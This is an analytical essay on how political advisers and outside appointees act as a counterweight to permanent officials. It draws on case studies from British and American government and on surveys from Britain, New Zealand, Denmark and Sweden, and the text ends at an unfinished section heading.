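Hughes, who worked at the Institute for Government, thinks the rules put ministers off, especially the requirement that both coalition parties approve an office. All five offices were set up after that requirement ended, which fits this explanation. But the 2015 election also gave ministers a new five-year parliament. In late 2013 they had less than eighteen months left, and an outside expert would have had to accept a job that might end at the election. Most departments still had no office after 2015, so the approval requirement cannot be the whole explanation.

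Hughes also blames the requirement to include someone who reported to the Implementation Unit. That rule remained after 2015 and may have deterred some of the ministers who held back. Others disliked the idea itself. David Willetts, a former business minister, called the offices "bonkers" because they would create "a second structure of mini experts within your own private office" and isolate ministers from their departments.

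I find the existence of easier routes the most convincing explanation, because it applies both before and after the 2015 election. The Civil Service Commission complained in its consultation *Review and Updating of the Recruitment Principles* (2014) of "a growing tendency" to use exceptions for anything unusual. Its *Annual Report and Accounts 2016-17* (2017) shows that departments recruited about 28,000 people in 2015–16, the year the first offices opened, and that 17 per cent of them, nearly 4,800 people, were recruited by exception. Most of these probably had nothing to do with ministers, since the exceptions also cover cases such as staff transfers and job schemes for unemployed people. But departments were clearly used to hiring without full competitions.

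Ministers could also change an ordinary private office. The Institute for Government (2023) heard of private offices that had brought in data analysts or taken on implementation work to suit a particular secretary of state. A minister who could get this support by asking had little reason to apply to the prime minister for an extended ministerial office.

### Was abolition a mistake?

Hughes argues that the government was wrong to drop the extended ministerial offices, because it had not properly evaluated them and ministers still lacked support. Former ministers had told the Institute for Government that they struggled to get started and wanted people with outside experience. She also argues that the model made the role of outside appointees clearer, and that without it the public would find it even harder to tell who ministers were bringing in.

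Her point about evaluation is strong, but her point about openness is weaker, since she says there was little transparency about who the offices appointed and why. Formal offices could have been more open than informal hiring, but only if the government had published the appointees' names and jobs. The institute had also campaigned for more ministerial support, so it was not a neutral judge of a reform that grew partly out of its own work.

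Low take-up shows that most ministers did not think this version worth the trouble, but not that they had enough help. In early 2015, before any of the offices had been set up, Kaye and Richards, two former special advisers, one Conservative and one Labour, proposed something bigger in a discussion paper, *The Role of Politicians*. They wanted every department to have outside policy advisers, up to five in a smaller department and up to ten in a large one, and an end to the five-year limit. They also wanted a principal policy adviser who could commission confidential second opinions on officials' advice. That would have been a more direct counterweight than anything Truss is known to have set up at Defra.

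Five offices are too few to show whether the model gave ministers better information or more control. The ministers who opened them were probably the keenest on the idea and might have got more out of outside experts than their colleagues would have. A useful evaluation would have needed a list of the offices' staff, and would have compared similar projects in departments with and without an office and asked both officials and ministers which advice had changed a decision.

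The critics' fears remain untested too. If each of the five offices had a one-in-five chance of seriously politicising its department, there would still be about a one-in-three chance that none of them did. A clean record over less than twenty months would therefore have given the government little evidence of what would happen if every department had an office for ten years.

### What ministers have used since

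After the offices ended, ministers went back to the other routes for bringing people into departments. The Institute for Government lists temporary appointments, secondments and an exception for people with highly specialist skills. Departments can decide whether to use these for less senior posts, but must be able to justify each use. The Civil Service Commission now calls the specialist route Exception 4, the number it previously used for the Extended Ministerial Offices. An open data expert could therefore still join a department without a full competition, and the minister would not need an Extended Ministerial Office to bring her in.

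Labour's use of these exceptions after the 2024 election caused a row. The Civil Service Commission (2024) reviewed departments' use of them that July and August and found fewer than usual for a period of that length. It was largely satisfied with departments' procedures, though some appointments lacked a full justification and some departments seemed to have no central record. Civil Service World's *Appointments row* adds that most were temporary appointments, which require no special expertise, and that the Commission found two minor record-keeping breaches in the Foreign Office.

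Critics objected to who got the jobs, so the small number of exceptions does not settle the dispute. The Commission did not reconsider individual decisions, so it did not rule on whether particular appointees should have been special advisers. Its task also did not include assessing whether the appointees gave ministers better advice.

Starmer and Burnham both appointed advisers directly in 2026. The Cabinet Office publishes the name of every special adviser once a year. Departments give the Commission an annual compliance statement accounting for less senior people who join by exception.

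## Cases: when a second source of advice helped and when it misled

The Extended Ministerial Offices closed with no published example of a bad decision they had prevented. Other counterweights are better documented, often because something went wrong and a committee or an inspector investigated. For each case, this section covers what the second source of advice knew that officials did not, whether the leader heard both sides, what changed, and what went wrong.

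### Ed Balls and the Bank of England

In 1992 Ed Balls, then a journalist at the Financial Times, argued in a Fabian Society pamphlet that the Bank of England, rather than the chancellor, should set interest rates. Two years later he became economic adviser to Gordon Brown, Labour's shadow chancellor, and developed the idea into a plan that a new government could use at once. Labour won the general election on 1 May 1997. On 6 May Brown announced that the Bank would set interest rates to meet an inflation target that the government would choose.

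Treasury officials already knew the arguments for making the Bank of England independent. Nigel Lawson, a Conservative chancellor, had proposed it to Margaret Thatcher in 1988, and she had refused. Ed Balls, Gordon Brown's adviser, had the advantage of knowing which version Brown could defend to the Labour Party. In that version, ministers kept control of the inflation target and outside experts sat on the committee that set interest rates. Officials could have only limited talks with the opposition before the election, so they couldn't have worked this out with Brown.

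Balls still needed the officials, who spent the bank holiday weekend after the election turning the scheme into something the Bank could operate. They could correct the details, but Brown and Tony Blair had already made the main decision without putting it to the full cabinet.

Every government since 1997 has kept the arrangement, but a companion reform did not last. Two weeks after the first announcement, Brown said that a new regulator would take over the supervision of banks. The Bank's governor, Eddie George, considered resigning because he had been given so little warning. After the 2007–2008 financial crisis, a later government gave much of the job back to the Bank. Brown's small circle could prepare a bold change quickly and without leaks, but the people who knew most about supervising banks had little chance to object.

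### Alan Walters and Nigel Lawson

Alan Walters, an academic economist, was Thatcher's personal economic adviser from 1981 to 1983 and returned to the job in 1989. In his first spell he told her that policy was too tight, which she was not hearing from the Treasury. Officials there judged policy by a broad measure of the money supply, which was growing fast and made policy look too loose. Jürg Niehans, a Swiss economist whose study Thatcher's outside advisers had commissioned, agreed with Walters. In March 1981 the government cut its borrowing sharply in the budget and lowered interest rates by two points. In a letter to The Times, 364 economists attacked its policy. Growth returned later that year, though economists still disagree about how much credit the budget deserves.

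By 1989 the argument was about the exchange rate mechanism, through which European governments kept their currencies within narrow bands against each other. Lawson wanted Britain to join. Walters warned that a fixed exchange rate would move British interest rates in the wrong direction. Suppose inflation is 8 per cent in Britain and 3 per cent in Germany, and British interest rates are higher to match. If investors trust the exchange rate to hold, they will move money to London to earn the higher rates. The chancellor then has to cut rates to stop the pound from rising, which makes inflation worse.

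Thatcher heard both sides at length, but currency traders heard them too. In October 1989 the press reported an article in which Walters had called the European system "half-baked". Lawson told Thatcher that Walters had to go, because nobody could tell whose views were government policy. She refused, and Lawson resigned as chancellor on 26 October. Walters, the adviser she had used as a check on Lawson, resigned the same day.

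Britain joined the mechanism in October 1990 and was forced out in September 1992. This supports Walters's conclusion better than his reasoning. He had warned that interest rates would be too low, but in 1992 they were too high for a country coming out of a recession, because Britain had to keep them in line with Germany's.

In private, Thatcher could use Walters's opinion to question Lawson. Once it was public, traders had reason to bet that she would overrule Lawson, which did damage in 1989 regardless of who was right.

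### Team B and the Soviet Union

Walters had evidence of his own. In 1976 the US government tried giving outside experts the same secret files that its own analysts used.

Each year the intelligence agencies assessed Soviet strategic forces in National Intelligence Estimates. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outsiders, wanted a rival assessment. According to Fandom's *Team B*, George H. W. Bush, the new head of the CIA, approved it by 26 May 1976 after checking with the White House, although his top analysts had argued against it. Sixteen outside experts formed three panels, which studied Soviet low-altitude air defenses, the accuracy of Soviet long-range missiles, and Soviet policy and objectives. The panel on policy and objectives, led by the Harvard professor Richard Pipes, became the best known.

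The CIA's *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives* (1976) shows that panel members received a library of material, could ask for more, and could arrange to meet government officials. They therefore worked from largely the same facts as the analysts and added a different way of reading them. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025), which is sympathetic to Team B, says analysts habitually judged each Soviet weapons program in isolation. A new missile viewed alone may look like a replacement for an old one, but viewed alongside new bombers and bomb shelters, it may look like part of a plan to win a war.

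*The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives*, a review in the CIA's files, supports much of this criticism, including the claim that the agencies put too little effort into understanding Soviet motives. But it finds that Team B documented its case poorly, and it calls the charge that the agencies had consistently underestimated Soviet intentions "far too simplistic".

The choice of members was a bigger problem. Militarist Monitor's *Team B Strategic Objectives Panel* quotes Paul Warnke, an arms control official, who complained that the panel consisted entirely of people who had "made careers of viewing the Soviet menace with alarm". The historian Anne Cahn pointed out that the panel's main conclusions had already appeared in public many times. If the members would have written much the same report without seeing the files, Bush could learn little from it about what the files contained.

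Warnke thought outsiders might usefully assess Soviet capabilities but could not produce a useful independent analysis of Soviet objectives. The distinction is a good one, because two teams that disagree about a missile's accuracy can look for more test data, whereas almost any weapons program could be motivated by either fear or aggression. Team B did badly where others could check its forecasts. It expected the Soviet Union to have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, roughly twice the real number.

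Bush got both sides in writing, clearly labeled. Team B's report opens by noting that it is one part of an experiment in competitive analysis and gives its authors' views. Accounts differ on how far it changed that year's official estimate. Its conclusions soon reached the press, and the exercise coincided with the founding of the second Committee on the Present Danger, a group that campaigned for a stronger defense. A subcommittee of the Senate's intelligence committee then examined the exercise and published *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978), with separate views from some members. Pipes and two colleagues had clearance to review the full version, a right of reply that few advisers in the later cases had.

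### The Pentagon's rival analysis of Iraq and al-Qaeda

Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, a Pentagon office under Douglas Feith, the under secretary of defense for policy and a Senate-confirmed appointee, independently studied links between Iraq and al-Qaeda. Like Team B, Feith's staff mostly reread reports that the intelligence agencies already had. They concluded that the relationship was closer than the agencies thought, partly because they gave more weight to reports that the agencies doubted, such as one that a hijacker of 11 September 2001 had met an Iraqi intelligence officer in Prague.

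*Text Version of DOD IG Report on the Office of Special Plans* (2007) records that in September 2005 Pat Roberts, the Republican chairman of the Senate intelligence committee, asked the Pentagon's inspector general to investigate. Carl Levin, a Democratic senator, made his own request two weeks later. Levin had already accused Feith's staff, in a report of October 2004, of producing the analysis to help make the case for war, and he cited that report in *Statement of Senator Carl Levin at the Senate Armed Services Committee Briefing* (2007).

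The inspector general's office issued a classified report on 9 February 2007, and he released a summary. According to the *Unclassified Executive Summary* (2007), the policy office produced and spread "alternative intelligence assessments" that included some conclusions inconsistent with the consensus of the intelligence agencies. The inspector general found this legal and authorized but inappropriate, because the office had not made clear to senior decision-makers that the agencies disagreed.

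The way the office briefed people made this worse. In August 2002 it presented its findings to George Tenet, then head of the CIA. In September it presented them to senior White House staff, with an extra slide criticizing how the agencies assessed such evidence. Tenet had not seen that slide, so he could not answer it. Feith's staff avoided the kind of open rebuttal that Krishna and Morgan recommend.

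Feith and his successor, Eric Edelman, both rejected the finding. In The New York Sun's *Pre-War Intel Inappropriate but not Illegal*, Feith called it "bizarre" to describe work as both authorized and inappropriate. Edelman replied that Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld and his deputy, Paul Wolfowitz, had directed the work (The Washington Times, 2007). The office's formal comments on the inspector general's draft (2007) began with a list of what it considered key errors. *IG Report* (2007), a Pentagon news story, stressed that this was the third finding that the office had acted legally and with authority.

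Edelman's point is a good defense against the charge that Feith's staff acted on their own. Leaders are entitled to ask their own people to question the CIA, and the CIA was badly wrong about Iraq's weapons. But Rumsfeld's approval doesn't show whether other readers knew they were reading a minority view. The 9/11 Commission later found no evidence that Iraq and al-Qaeda had worked together operationally. President Bush had other reasons to invade, so nobody can say how much the briefing influenced the decision.

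### Jo Moore and Martin Sixsmith

The best-known scandal about a British special adviser involved Jo Moore, a press specialist who handled the media for Stephen Byers, the secretary of state for transport, local government and the regions. It had almost nothing to do with policy advice. Tony Wright, the Labour MP who chaired the Public Administration Committee, explained in a debate (Hansard, 2003) that the new Labour government had thought the civil service ill equipped for professional media work and had begun to use its own people.

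On 11 September 2001, after aircraft hit the World Trade Center but before the towers fell, Moore sent an e-mail saying it was now "a very good day" to put out anything the department wanted to bury. She suggested councillors' expenses. Someone outside the civil service leaked the message some weeks later, according to Stanley's *Jo Moore and Martin Sixsmith*. Moore apologised and kept her job.

The permanent secretary, Sir Richard Mottram, could have recommended dismissal, but The Independent reported that he advised Byers that the e-mail was not a serious enough offence under the civil service code. He later said Byers should not have asked him to apply that code to a special adviser.

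The feud between Moore and the press office continued. Byers told the Commons that in February 2002 a few press officers briefed journalists that a line from the prime minister's spokesman was wrong (Hansard, 2002). Mottram then told Byers that neither Moore nor Martin Sixsmith, the department's director of communications, could stay. Moore resigned, and Sixsmith disputed the announcement that he had resigned too. By the summer Byers had resigned, Mottram had moved to another post, and the government had abolished the department.

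The Public Administration Committee's *These Unfortunate Events* (July 2002) blamed both sides. It described Moore as an "unusually active" adviser who took on "executive" and "management" tasks without following proper procedures, according to The Independent's *MPs demand safeguards to stop 'bullying spin doctors'*. The committee found that Mottram was "ultimately powerless" to control her because she seemed to have Byers's protection. It also found that a small group of officials had broken basic principles of public service by leaking against her.

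Stanley thinks the committee exaggerated. He argues that Mottram could have dismissed Moore if her conduct deserved it, and that Byers was entitled to a head of communications he trusted. He is probably right about Sixsmith. But a power to dismiss is of little use if the permanent secretary thinks the minister will resist, which is why Wright held Byers responsible. Wright argued that a minister who had written Moore's e-mail would have had to resign, so the adviser should have gone too.

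Some safeguards worked. The Independent's *Wily ways of the civil servant at the hub of a crisis* reports that the cabinet secretary told MPs that officials had "quite properly declined" a request from Moore. Wright said that the department's other special adviser worked constructively with officials throughout. Both advisers served the same minister under the same rules, so the trouble had more to do with Moore's personality and her media job than with the existence of special advisers.

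The affair led the government to commission an outside review of its communications and to start training new special advisers, but the government rejected the committee's proposal to advertise their jobs. Wright wanted a law setting out what advisers may not do, and Parliament did not pass one until 2010.

### Javid, Cummings and control from No 10

Byers protected his adviser, but Sajid Javid, the chancellor, could not protect his own in February 2020. Boris Johnson's chief adviser, Dominic Cummings, was already managing special advisers across the government, and in August 2019 he had dismissed Javid's media adviser without telling Javid first. During a reshuffle, Johnson told Javid that he could remain chancellor if he replaced all his advisers with a team shared with No 10, but Javid resigned instead.

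Global Government Forum's *UK PM's chief adviser 'getting in the way' of good government* reports that No 10 was also moving other ministers' advisers between departments and requiring them to report directly to Cummings. Dave Penman, head of the senior officials' union, said this was "all about control".

Javid's successor, Rishi Sunak, accepted the shared team. Johnson could have defended it by pointing to 1989, when Thatcher and her chancellor were publicly at odds. But a chancellor needs an adviser who can tell him that No 10 is wrong about a tax, and one whom No 10 can dismiss has good reason to keep quiet. The arrangement also hurts the prime minister, because Treasury advice is less useful to him if the people giving it have first found out what he wants to hear. It did not last long. Cummings left in November 2020, and ministers reportedly took back daily management of their own advisers.

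In November 2025 the official Covid-19 inquiry reported on how the centre of government had worked in 2020. It concluded that Cummings "strayed far from the proper role" of a special adviser by seeking to make key decisions, according to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry*. The inquiry found that he had a part in the departure of Sir Mark Sedwill, the cabinet secretary, and tried to have a second senior official, Helen MacNamara, moved to another department. Both actions "likely contravened" the ban on advisers managing the civil service. Sedwill's departure distracted the government at a critical time in the pandemic and made some officials less confident about challenging others.

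Cummings may also have given Johnson better information about the pandemic. He told MPs in May 2021 that he and Ben Warner, a data scientist he had brought into No 10, warned Johnson in mid-March 2020 that the existing plan would overwhelm the hospitals. Johnson ordered a lockdown on 23 March. This is Cummings's account of his own success, and some scientists outside No 10 were giving similar warnings, but it's a plausible example of an adviser with technical help catching a mistake in an official plan. Cummings then made officials less willing to point out mistakes themselves.

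### FEMA under James Lee Witt and Michael Brown

According to Lewis, FEMA, the federal disaster agency, had two to three times as many political appointees as other agencies its size. *Staffing Up*, Hult's review of Lewis's 2008 book on presidential appointments, repeats his account that no director between 1979 and 1992 had experience managing emergencies and that appointees and career officials got on badly. The agency then handled several disasters poorly, including Hurricane Andrew in 1992, which hurt the first President Bush's chances of re-election.

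James Lee Witt, Bill Clinton's director of the Federal Emergency Management Agency, was a friend of the president from Arkansas, so his appointment looked like patronage. But Witt had worked in emergency management. He cut the number of appointees and filled senior posts with career officials and others with disaster experience. He could therefore judge what his staff told him, and the president listened to him. Hult credits him with showing that an appointee can revive a troubled agency, and that an agency may do better with fewer appointees.

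The number of appointees rose again under George W. Bush. His first FEMA director, Joseph Allbaugh, had run his 2000 campaign and had some experience of emergencies. Many experienced career staff left during Allbaugh's two years, as The Wilson Quarterly's *Heck of a Job, Appointee!* (2013) notes. Even so, by most accounts FEMA responded well to the attacks of 11 September 2001.

Michael Brown, a friend of Allbaugh's, succeeded him as head of FEMA in 2003. Brown had spent ten years monitoring horse-show judges for the International Arabian Horse Association before joining the agency as its general counsel in 2001. FEMA performed very badly when Hurricane Katrina struck New Orleans and the Gulf Coast in 2005, and Brown e-mailed a deputy to ask "Can I quit now?" during the disaster.

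FEMA under Brown differed from FEMA under Witt in more than the director's experience. In 2003 FEMA became part of the new Department of Homeland Security, so its director lost his direct link to the White House. The move damaged morale, many staff left, and FEMA lost much of its preparedness staff and budget to other parts of the department. It also delayed a national plan for responding to disasters and left people unsure who was in charge. Katrina was also a much larger disaster than most of those Witt faced. Witt would probably have done better than Brown in 2005, but he would have had a weaker agency than the one he ran in the 1990s.

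Brown added little to what the career staff knew, and the president heard less from FEMA than before. Witt's reforms depended on him and on the president who backed him, and they did not survive a new administration with other priorities.

### Porter Goss at the CIA

In 2004 President Bush chose Porter Goss to run the CIA. Goss had been a CIA officer as a young man and had chaired the House intelligence committee, so he knew far more about his agency than Brown knew about disasters. He brought four aides with him from Congress.

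According to Lewis, Goss then shut the top career managers out of high-level decisions, and they clashed with his aides. About 20 senior career managers left, including the agency's deputy chief, its third in command and the head of analysis.

Members of Congress split largely according to whether they shared the administration's views on policy. Senator John McCain, a Republican, called the CIA a "rogue" agency and said Goss should do whatever was necessary to reform it. Jane Harman, a Democrat in the House, warned that the agency might implode. Whether someone sees the departures as progress will depend on whether they worry more about the agency working against the president or about who is left to warn of the next attack.

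Goss gained control over who ran the CIA, at least for a time. No public evidence shows that this made the president better informed, but much of the evidence that could settle the question is secret. Goss left in 2006, less than two years after he arrived. His successor inherited an agency that had lost many of its most experienced managers.

### Comparing the cases

| Case | What the second source added | Did the leader hear both sides? | What changed | What went wrong |
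| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Balls, 1997 | A scheme Brown could defend | Mostly on the details | The Bank set interest rates | Little warning about banking supervision |
| Walters, 1989 | A case against a fixed exchange rate | Yes | Thatcher had support for resisting Lawson | Both men resigned |
| Team B, 1976 | Another reading of the same files | Yes | A harsher view of Soviet aims gained publicity | A one-sided panel |
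| Pentagon, 2002 | Another reading of the same reports | Not clearly | Senior officials heard of closer links | The briefers hid the extent of disagreement |
| Moore, 2001–02 | Media skills | Yes, on her conduct | A review of communications | A feud and several lost jobs |
| Cummings, 2020 | Technical help and central control | Less as officials lost confidence | No 10 controlled the chancellor's advisers | Officials challenged less |
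| Witt, 1990s | Experience of emergencies | Yes | FEMA recovered | The gains did not last |
| Brown, 2005 | Little | Less than under Witt | FEMA had an inexperienced director | The response to Katrina |
| Goss, 2004–06 | Experience of the CIA | No, he excluded career managers | New people ran the agency | About 20 senior managers left |

Balls and Witt had knowledge their leaders could use, and both relied on permanent officials to put it into practice. Goss had relevant knowledge too, but he shut out the people who could have corrected him. An adviser's or appointee's expertise therefore seems to help most when it adds to the officials' expertise. The comparison is suggestive at best, since the CIA and FEMA do very different work and Goss faced a more hostile staff.

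Team B and Feith's office had little new information. Both offered a leader a more alarming interpretation of facts the analysts already had. This can be valuable when analysts share a blind spot, and according to the CIA's own review, Team B had found one. But the leader has to know that experts disagree and what they disagree about. Bush could compare the two assessments of the Soviet Union, while the White House staff who saw Feith's briefing could not easily compare it with the analysts' assessment.

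Thatcher's case shows that hearing both sides isn't enough. She had two well-informed economists with opposing views, much as the models recommend, but both resigned because she could neither settle their dispute nor keep it private.

### Why failures are easier to find

These cases are a poor guide to how often advisers help, because Parliament and Congress investigate failures. When an adviser notices a mistake in a draft and the official quickly corrects it, there is no inquiry, and perhaps nobody else learns of it.

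Suppose that out of 100 advisers, 30 prevent a serious mistake, 10 cause one, and 60 make little difference. If committees and journalists uncover 8 of the 10 harmful cases, but only 3 of the 30 helpful ones appear in memoirs, the published record will contain 8 failures and 3 successes. A reader would conclude that advisers do harm more than twice as often as they help, when in this example they help three times as often.

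Researchers at University College London's Constitution Unit counted 26 cases between 1997 and 2013 in which someone publicly accused a special adviser of misconduct. With about 75 advisers in post at a time, that is roughly one case for every 45 years of adviser service. Media advisers featured in all but one case, and policy advisers in just under a fifth. These cases are therefore evidence mainly about advisers who deal with journalists, and a weak basis for judging special advisers as a whole.

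But quiet failures also go unrecorded. If an adviser keeps a sound warning from a minister and the policy then does slightly worse than it might have, the minister will not know about the warning. Successes also tend to come to light through the people who claim credit for them, as with Cummings's account of March 2020. We therefore cannot assume that all the missing cases favour advisers. A fairer test requires choosing cases before anyone knows how they turned out, for example by questioning every adviser in post in a given year or by grading every program that a government runs.

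## What ministers, advisers and officials report

Researchers in several countries have asked ministers, advisers and permanent officials about their everyday work. The answers cover many advisers who never caused a scandal, so they give a better picture of normal practice than the published cases. But none of the respondents is neutral, since ministers are describing people they hired and officials are describing people who compete with them for the minister's attention.

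### How British advisers spend their time

In February and March 2011, staff and students at the London School of Economics surveyed people who had been special advisers under Tony Blair and Gordon Brown. In *New Life at the Top*, the LSE GV314 Group (2012) estimated that 292 people had held the job. It found contact details for 212 of them and received 125 valid replies, a response rate of 59 per cent. It also interviewed 26 former advisers, some of whom may also have answered the anonymous questionnaire.

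Of those who replied, 107 described how they had divided their time.

| Type of work | All or most of the time | Some of the time | Little or no time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Communicating about the department's work | 63 | 31 | 13 |
| Helping to design policy | 59 | 25 | 23 |
| Making sure policy was carried out | 36 | 26 | 45 |

Communication meant dealing with journalists, interest groups and members of parliament, and much of this was the party political side of acting as a counterweight. Few advisers did only media work. Helping to design policy could mean either supplying information or challenging official advice, and the questionnaire did not distinguish between the two. Advisers spent the least time checking that officials carried out decisions, although Blair's government put great emphasis on delivery.

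In the same survey, 87 of the 122 advisers who answered were in daily contact with officials below the senior level in their own department, but only 20 spoke to interest groups every day. Most heard from them at least once a week, but an adviser who talks mainly to the department may still miss what its officials miss.

Advisers reported little conflict with officials. Sixty-eight per cent said their advice tended to agree with that of senior civil servants more often than not, 11 per cent said it did not, and 20 per cent said they advised on different things. None of the 21 advisers who concentrated on policy reported a general tendency to disagree.

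Advisers' agreement with official advice could mean that the advice was usually sound, or that advisers had already influenced it. A former Home Office adviser described meeting officials when a submission was half finished to explain what the secretary of state had meant. If officials rewrote the paper after such a meeting, the adviser would naturally agree with the version that reached the minister.

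Advisers also had reasons to avoid conflict with officials. One told the LSE group that an adviser on bad terms with the private office might not get invitations to meetings or copies of important papers. Advisers who depend on officials' goodwill for this access may hesitate to criticise them.

Sometimes advisers and officials worked together to restrain a politician. One adviser rallied the department's officials against a No 10 plan for a policy paper that her minister opposed. Two others enlisted officials to help talk their own minister out of something they considered politically unwise. Such alliances may benefit a minister, but they are very different from an adviser checking officials.

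About 71 per cent of advisers agreed that officials often used them to find out what the minister wanted. When the LSE group asked advisers how they mostly learned the minister's views, half mentioned informal meetings, 45 per cent their general knowledge of the minister, and only 10 per cent written instructions. An adviser who tells an official what the minister wants may therefore be making a well-informed guess.

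These were Labour advisers looking back after their party had lost power, and many had worked in government for years. Their successors had less time to learn. The Institute for Government (2020) found that 58 of the 109 advisers in post in December 2019 had joined the government within the previous year and another 21 had moved from a different government job, so 72 per cent were new to government or to their role.

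Labour's advisers after 2024 had a similar problem. McAlary (2025), in *Labour's special advisers*, writes that most had no recent experience of government and that many struggled to define their role or work well with officials. Officials wanted more direction from ministers and advisers. The article is expert commentary, not a survey, but it suggests that the harmony the LSE group found may depend on experience.

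### What ministers say they gained

Ministers usually say that advisers help them cope with the job. A team at University College London's Constitution Unit built a comprehensive database of special advisers. Yong and Hazell (2014) drew on this research in *Special Advisers* and concluded that advisers were a valuable part of British government. Ministers needed this help because they were overloaded, felt isolated in their departments and wanted someone who could be political.

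An adviser can meet all three needs without finding a mistake in officials' papers. An overloaded minister benefits from someone who reads the papers first, but she may then read less herself. An isolated minister may feel more confident with a loyal colleague beside her, even if the colleague knows nothing about the subject.

Tony Benn, a Labour cabinet minister in the 1970s, said that having advisers "absolutely transformed my life in the department" and greatly strengthened the minister's control. But a former official from the same period said many advisers had been "killed off by not getting the data". Both could be right, because an adviser can help a minister press for what she already wants without having the figures needed to judge whether it will work.

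In New Zealand, researchers asked ministers why they appointed advisers. According to Democratic Audit's *Ministers appoint special advisers for their policy expertise* (2014), most of the ministers who took part saw advisers as a response to the demands of government, and valued policy expertise as much as partisan views. This differs from the usual explanation, that ministers distrust their officials or would prefer to follow opinion polls. It is better evidence that ministers wanted information, though it covers what they hoped for when they hired advisers, not what they learned afterwards.

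Advisers may also reinforce a minister's impatience. Yong and Hazell describe an adviser who told senior officials that a new secretary of state expected to stay for 18 months at most, so his priorities would be whatever he could achieve in that time. This gave officials clear direction, but also a reason not to propose a reform that needed three years of preparation.

Ministers have a reason to speak well of their advisers, since they chose them. A minister who says her adviser misled her also admits that she picked the wrong person and believed him.

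### Gatekeeping in New Zealand

The best survey evidence on gatekeeping comes from officials in New Zealand, where special advisers are called ministerial advisers. For *Ministerial Advisers, Politicization and the Retreat from Westminster*, Eichbaum and Shaw (2007) sent a questionnaire in early 2005 to 546 senior officials in 20 government departments and the police, and received 188 replies (34 per cent).

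The officials were mostly relaxed about advisers. Describing their own dealings with them, 73 per cent said relations were generally positive and only 5 per cent generally negative. Some thought advisers improved official advice. One said that with an adviser around, "every angle and argument needs to be covered and countered." Others shared the view of Britain's Cabinet Office that advisers protected officials' impartiality.

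Eichbaum and Shaw also combined 21 questions into a score out of 105. The average was 61.5, slightly below the 63 that someone would score by answering "neither agree nor disagree" to every question. This suggests neutrality at best, although Eichbaum and Shaw took it as a sign that officials were rather favourable to advisers. The answers to individual questions are more useful.

*From ménage à trois back to pas de deux?* (Shaw and Eichbaum, 2020) reports a 2017 survey that repeated many of the questions. This time 640 people replied, about 10 per cent of those who received the survey.

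| Statement about advisers | Agreed in 2005 | Agreed in 2017 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Their relations with officials are generally positive | 67% | 45% |
| They make a positive contribution to policy | 52% | 45% |
| They hinder officials' access to ministers | 22% | 32% |
| They prevent departmental advice from reaching ministers | 15% | 31% |
| They do not encourage free and frank advice on all the options | 36% | 43% |
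| They try to keep certain items off the policy agenda | 48% | 48% |

The share who said advisers stopped advice from reaching ministers doubled. One official described an adviser who withheld documents she disliked from the minister. She also limited the subjects officials could cover and sometimes insisted on an off-the-record conversation instead of a written paper. In that case the minister loses the advice and nobody can later prove that officials gave it.

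The two surveys reached different people, however. In 2005 a government unit distributed the questionnaire, and 87 per cent of the respondents who gave their rank came from the top three levels of management. The State Services Commission, the agency that oversaw the public service, declined to support the second survey, so Shaw and Eichbaum turned to a professional association, which sent the questionnaire to its members. Only 47 per cent of those respondents were in the top three levels, and 17 per cent had no contact with advisers at all.

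This could explain some of the change, because in 2005 less experienced officials were more likely to say that advisers blocked advice. But in 2017 opinions differed little by rank or length of service. The government also changed between the surveys, so officials were describing a different group of advisers.

Low response rates make the trend still less certain. If everyone who did not answer the 2017 survey would have denied that advisers blocked advice, only about 3 per cent of those invited would have agreed that they did. The same calculation for 2005 gives about 5 per cent. This assumption is extreme, but it shows that the figures alone cannot establish that gatekeeping became more common. A substantial number of officials did, however, believe it was happening.

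### Blocking advice or changing it

Shaw and Eichbaum distinguish between advisers pressing officials to change their advice and advisers interfering with the process, for example by keeping officials out of a meeting or a paper off the minister's desk. They argue that advisers will find it easier to block advice than to change it. Officials can refuse to alter what the department writes, but the adviser works next to the minister.

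This argument is persuasive, though Shaw and Eichbaum say researchers still need to compare how often each happens. Direct pressure does occur. In 2005 one senior official reported that staff had faced four years of growing pressure to write advice supporting particular political positions. When asked whether advisers put officials' impartiality at risk, 36 per cent of respondents said yes, 39 per cent said no and the rest were undecided.

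Advisers can also put pressure on officials without an argument. If officials know that an adviser will reject an option, they may leave it out of the paper before the adviser sees it, so neither the minister nor a later inquiry will find a deleted paragraph. In 2017, 53 per cent of New Zealand respondents thought officials had become less likely to give ministers comprehensive, free and frank advice. That could reflect advisers' behaviour, but ministers and senior managers may also discourage candour.

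An adviser would describe some of this filtering as good management. A minister who has ruled out a new tax does not need six papers about its design, and research that Shaw and Eichbaum cite finds that ministers value advisers who filter advice well. But it matters whether the minister knows what the adviser has held back, because an adviser who withholds papers she doesn't know exist has made the decision for her. If she sees a list of the missing papers, she can ask for one.

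Gatekeeping may be easier in New Zealand than in Britain. New Zealand ministers and their advisers work in a building next to parliament, away from their departments. The LSE group found that British advisers generally worked in or alongside the minister's private office, whose officials are more likely to notice when a paper goes missing. Applying the New Zealand percentages to Whitehall is therefore risky.

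### Useful contest in Denmark and Sweden

Denmark and Sweden have similar political systems but organise political advice differently. Niklasson and Christiansen report in *Politicisation One Way or Another* that in Denmark, permanent officials hold the administrative posts, and ministers have a few political advisers with no administrative responsibility. Swedish ministers also have state secretaries, political recruits who hold some of the most senior posts in the ministry. Danish advisers therefore resemble British special advisers, while Swedish state secretaries are closer to American political appointees.

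In *Administrative Politicization or Contestability?*, Öhberg, Munk Christiansen and Niklasson (2017) used survey answers from 657 officials in managerial posts in Denmark and Sweden to examine whether political recruits damaged neutral competence or gave officials useful competition. Swedish state secretaries restricted officials' access to ministers but did not substantially politicize the policy process. Danish officials felt more competition from their few advisers than Swedish officials did from their larger political staff.

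The result on access makes sense, because a state secretary stands between the minister and the officials in the hierarchy. The result on competition is more surprising, and suggests that a minister might get more challenge from a few advisers outside the hierarchy than from many appointees inside it. But the survey measured how much competition officials felt, and Danish officials may notice it more because they are used to having the minister to themselves.

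More competition does not always help the minister. In a study of British advisers, Kakabadse found that relentlessly pushing the minister's agenda was counterproductive for both the minister and the officials. Advisers did more to help carry out policy when they found common ground between the two sides. This fits what the LSE group heard about good relations with the private office. But an adviser who always looks for common ground may stop asking officials awkward questions.

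### Who runs American agencies, and who leaves

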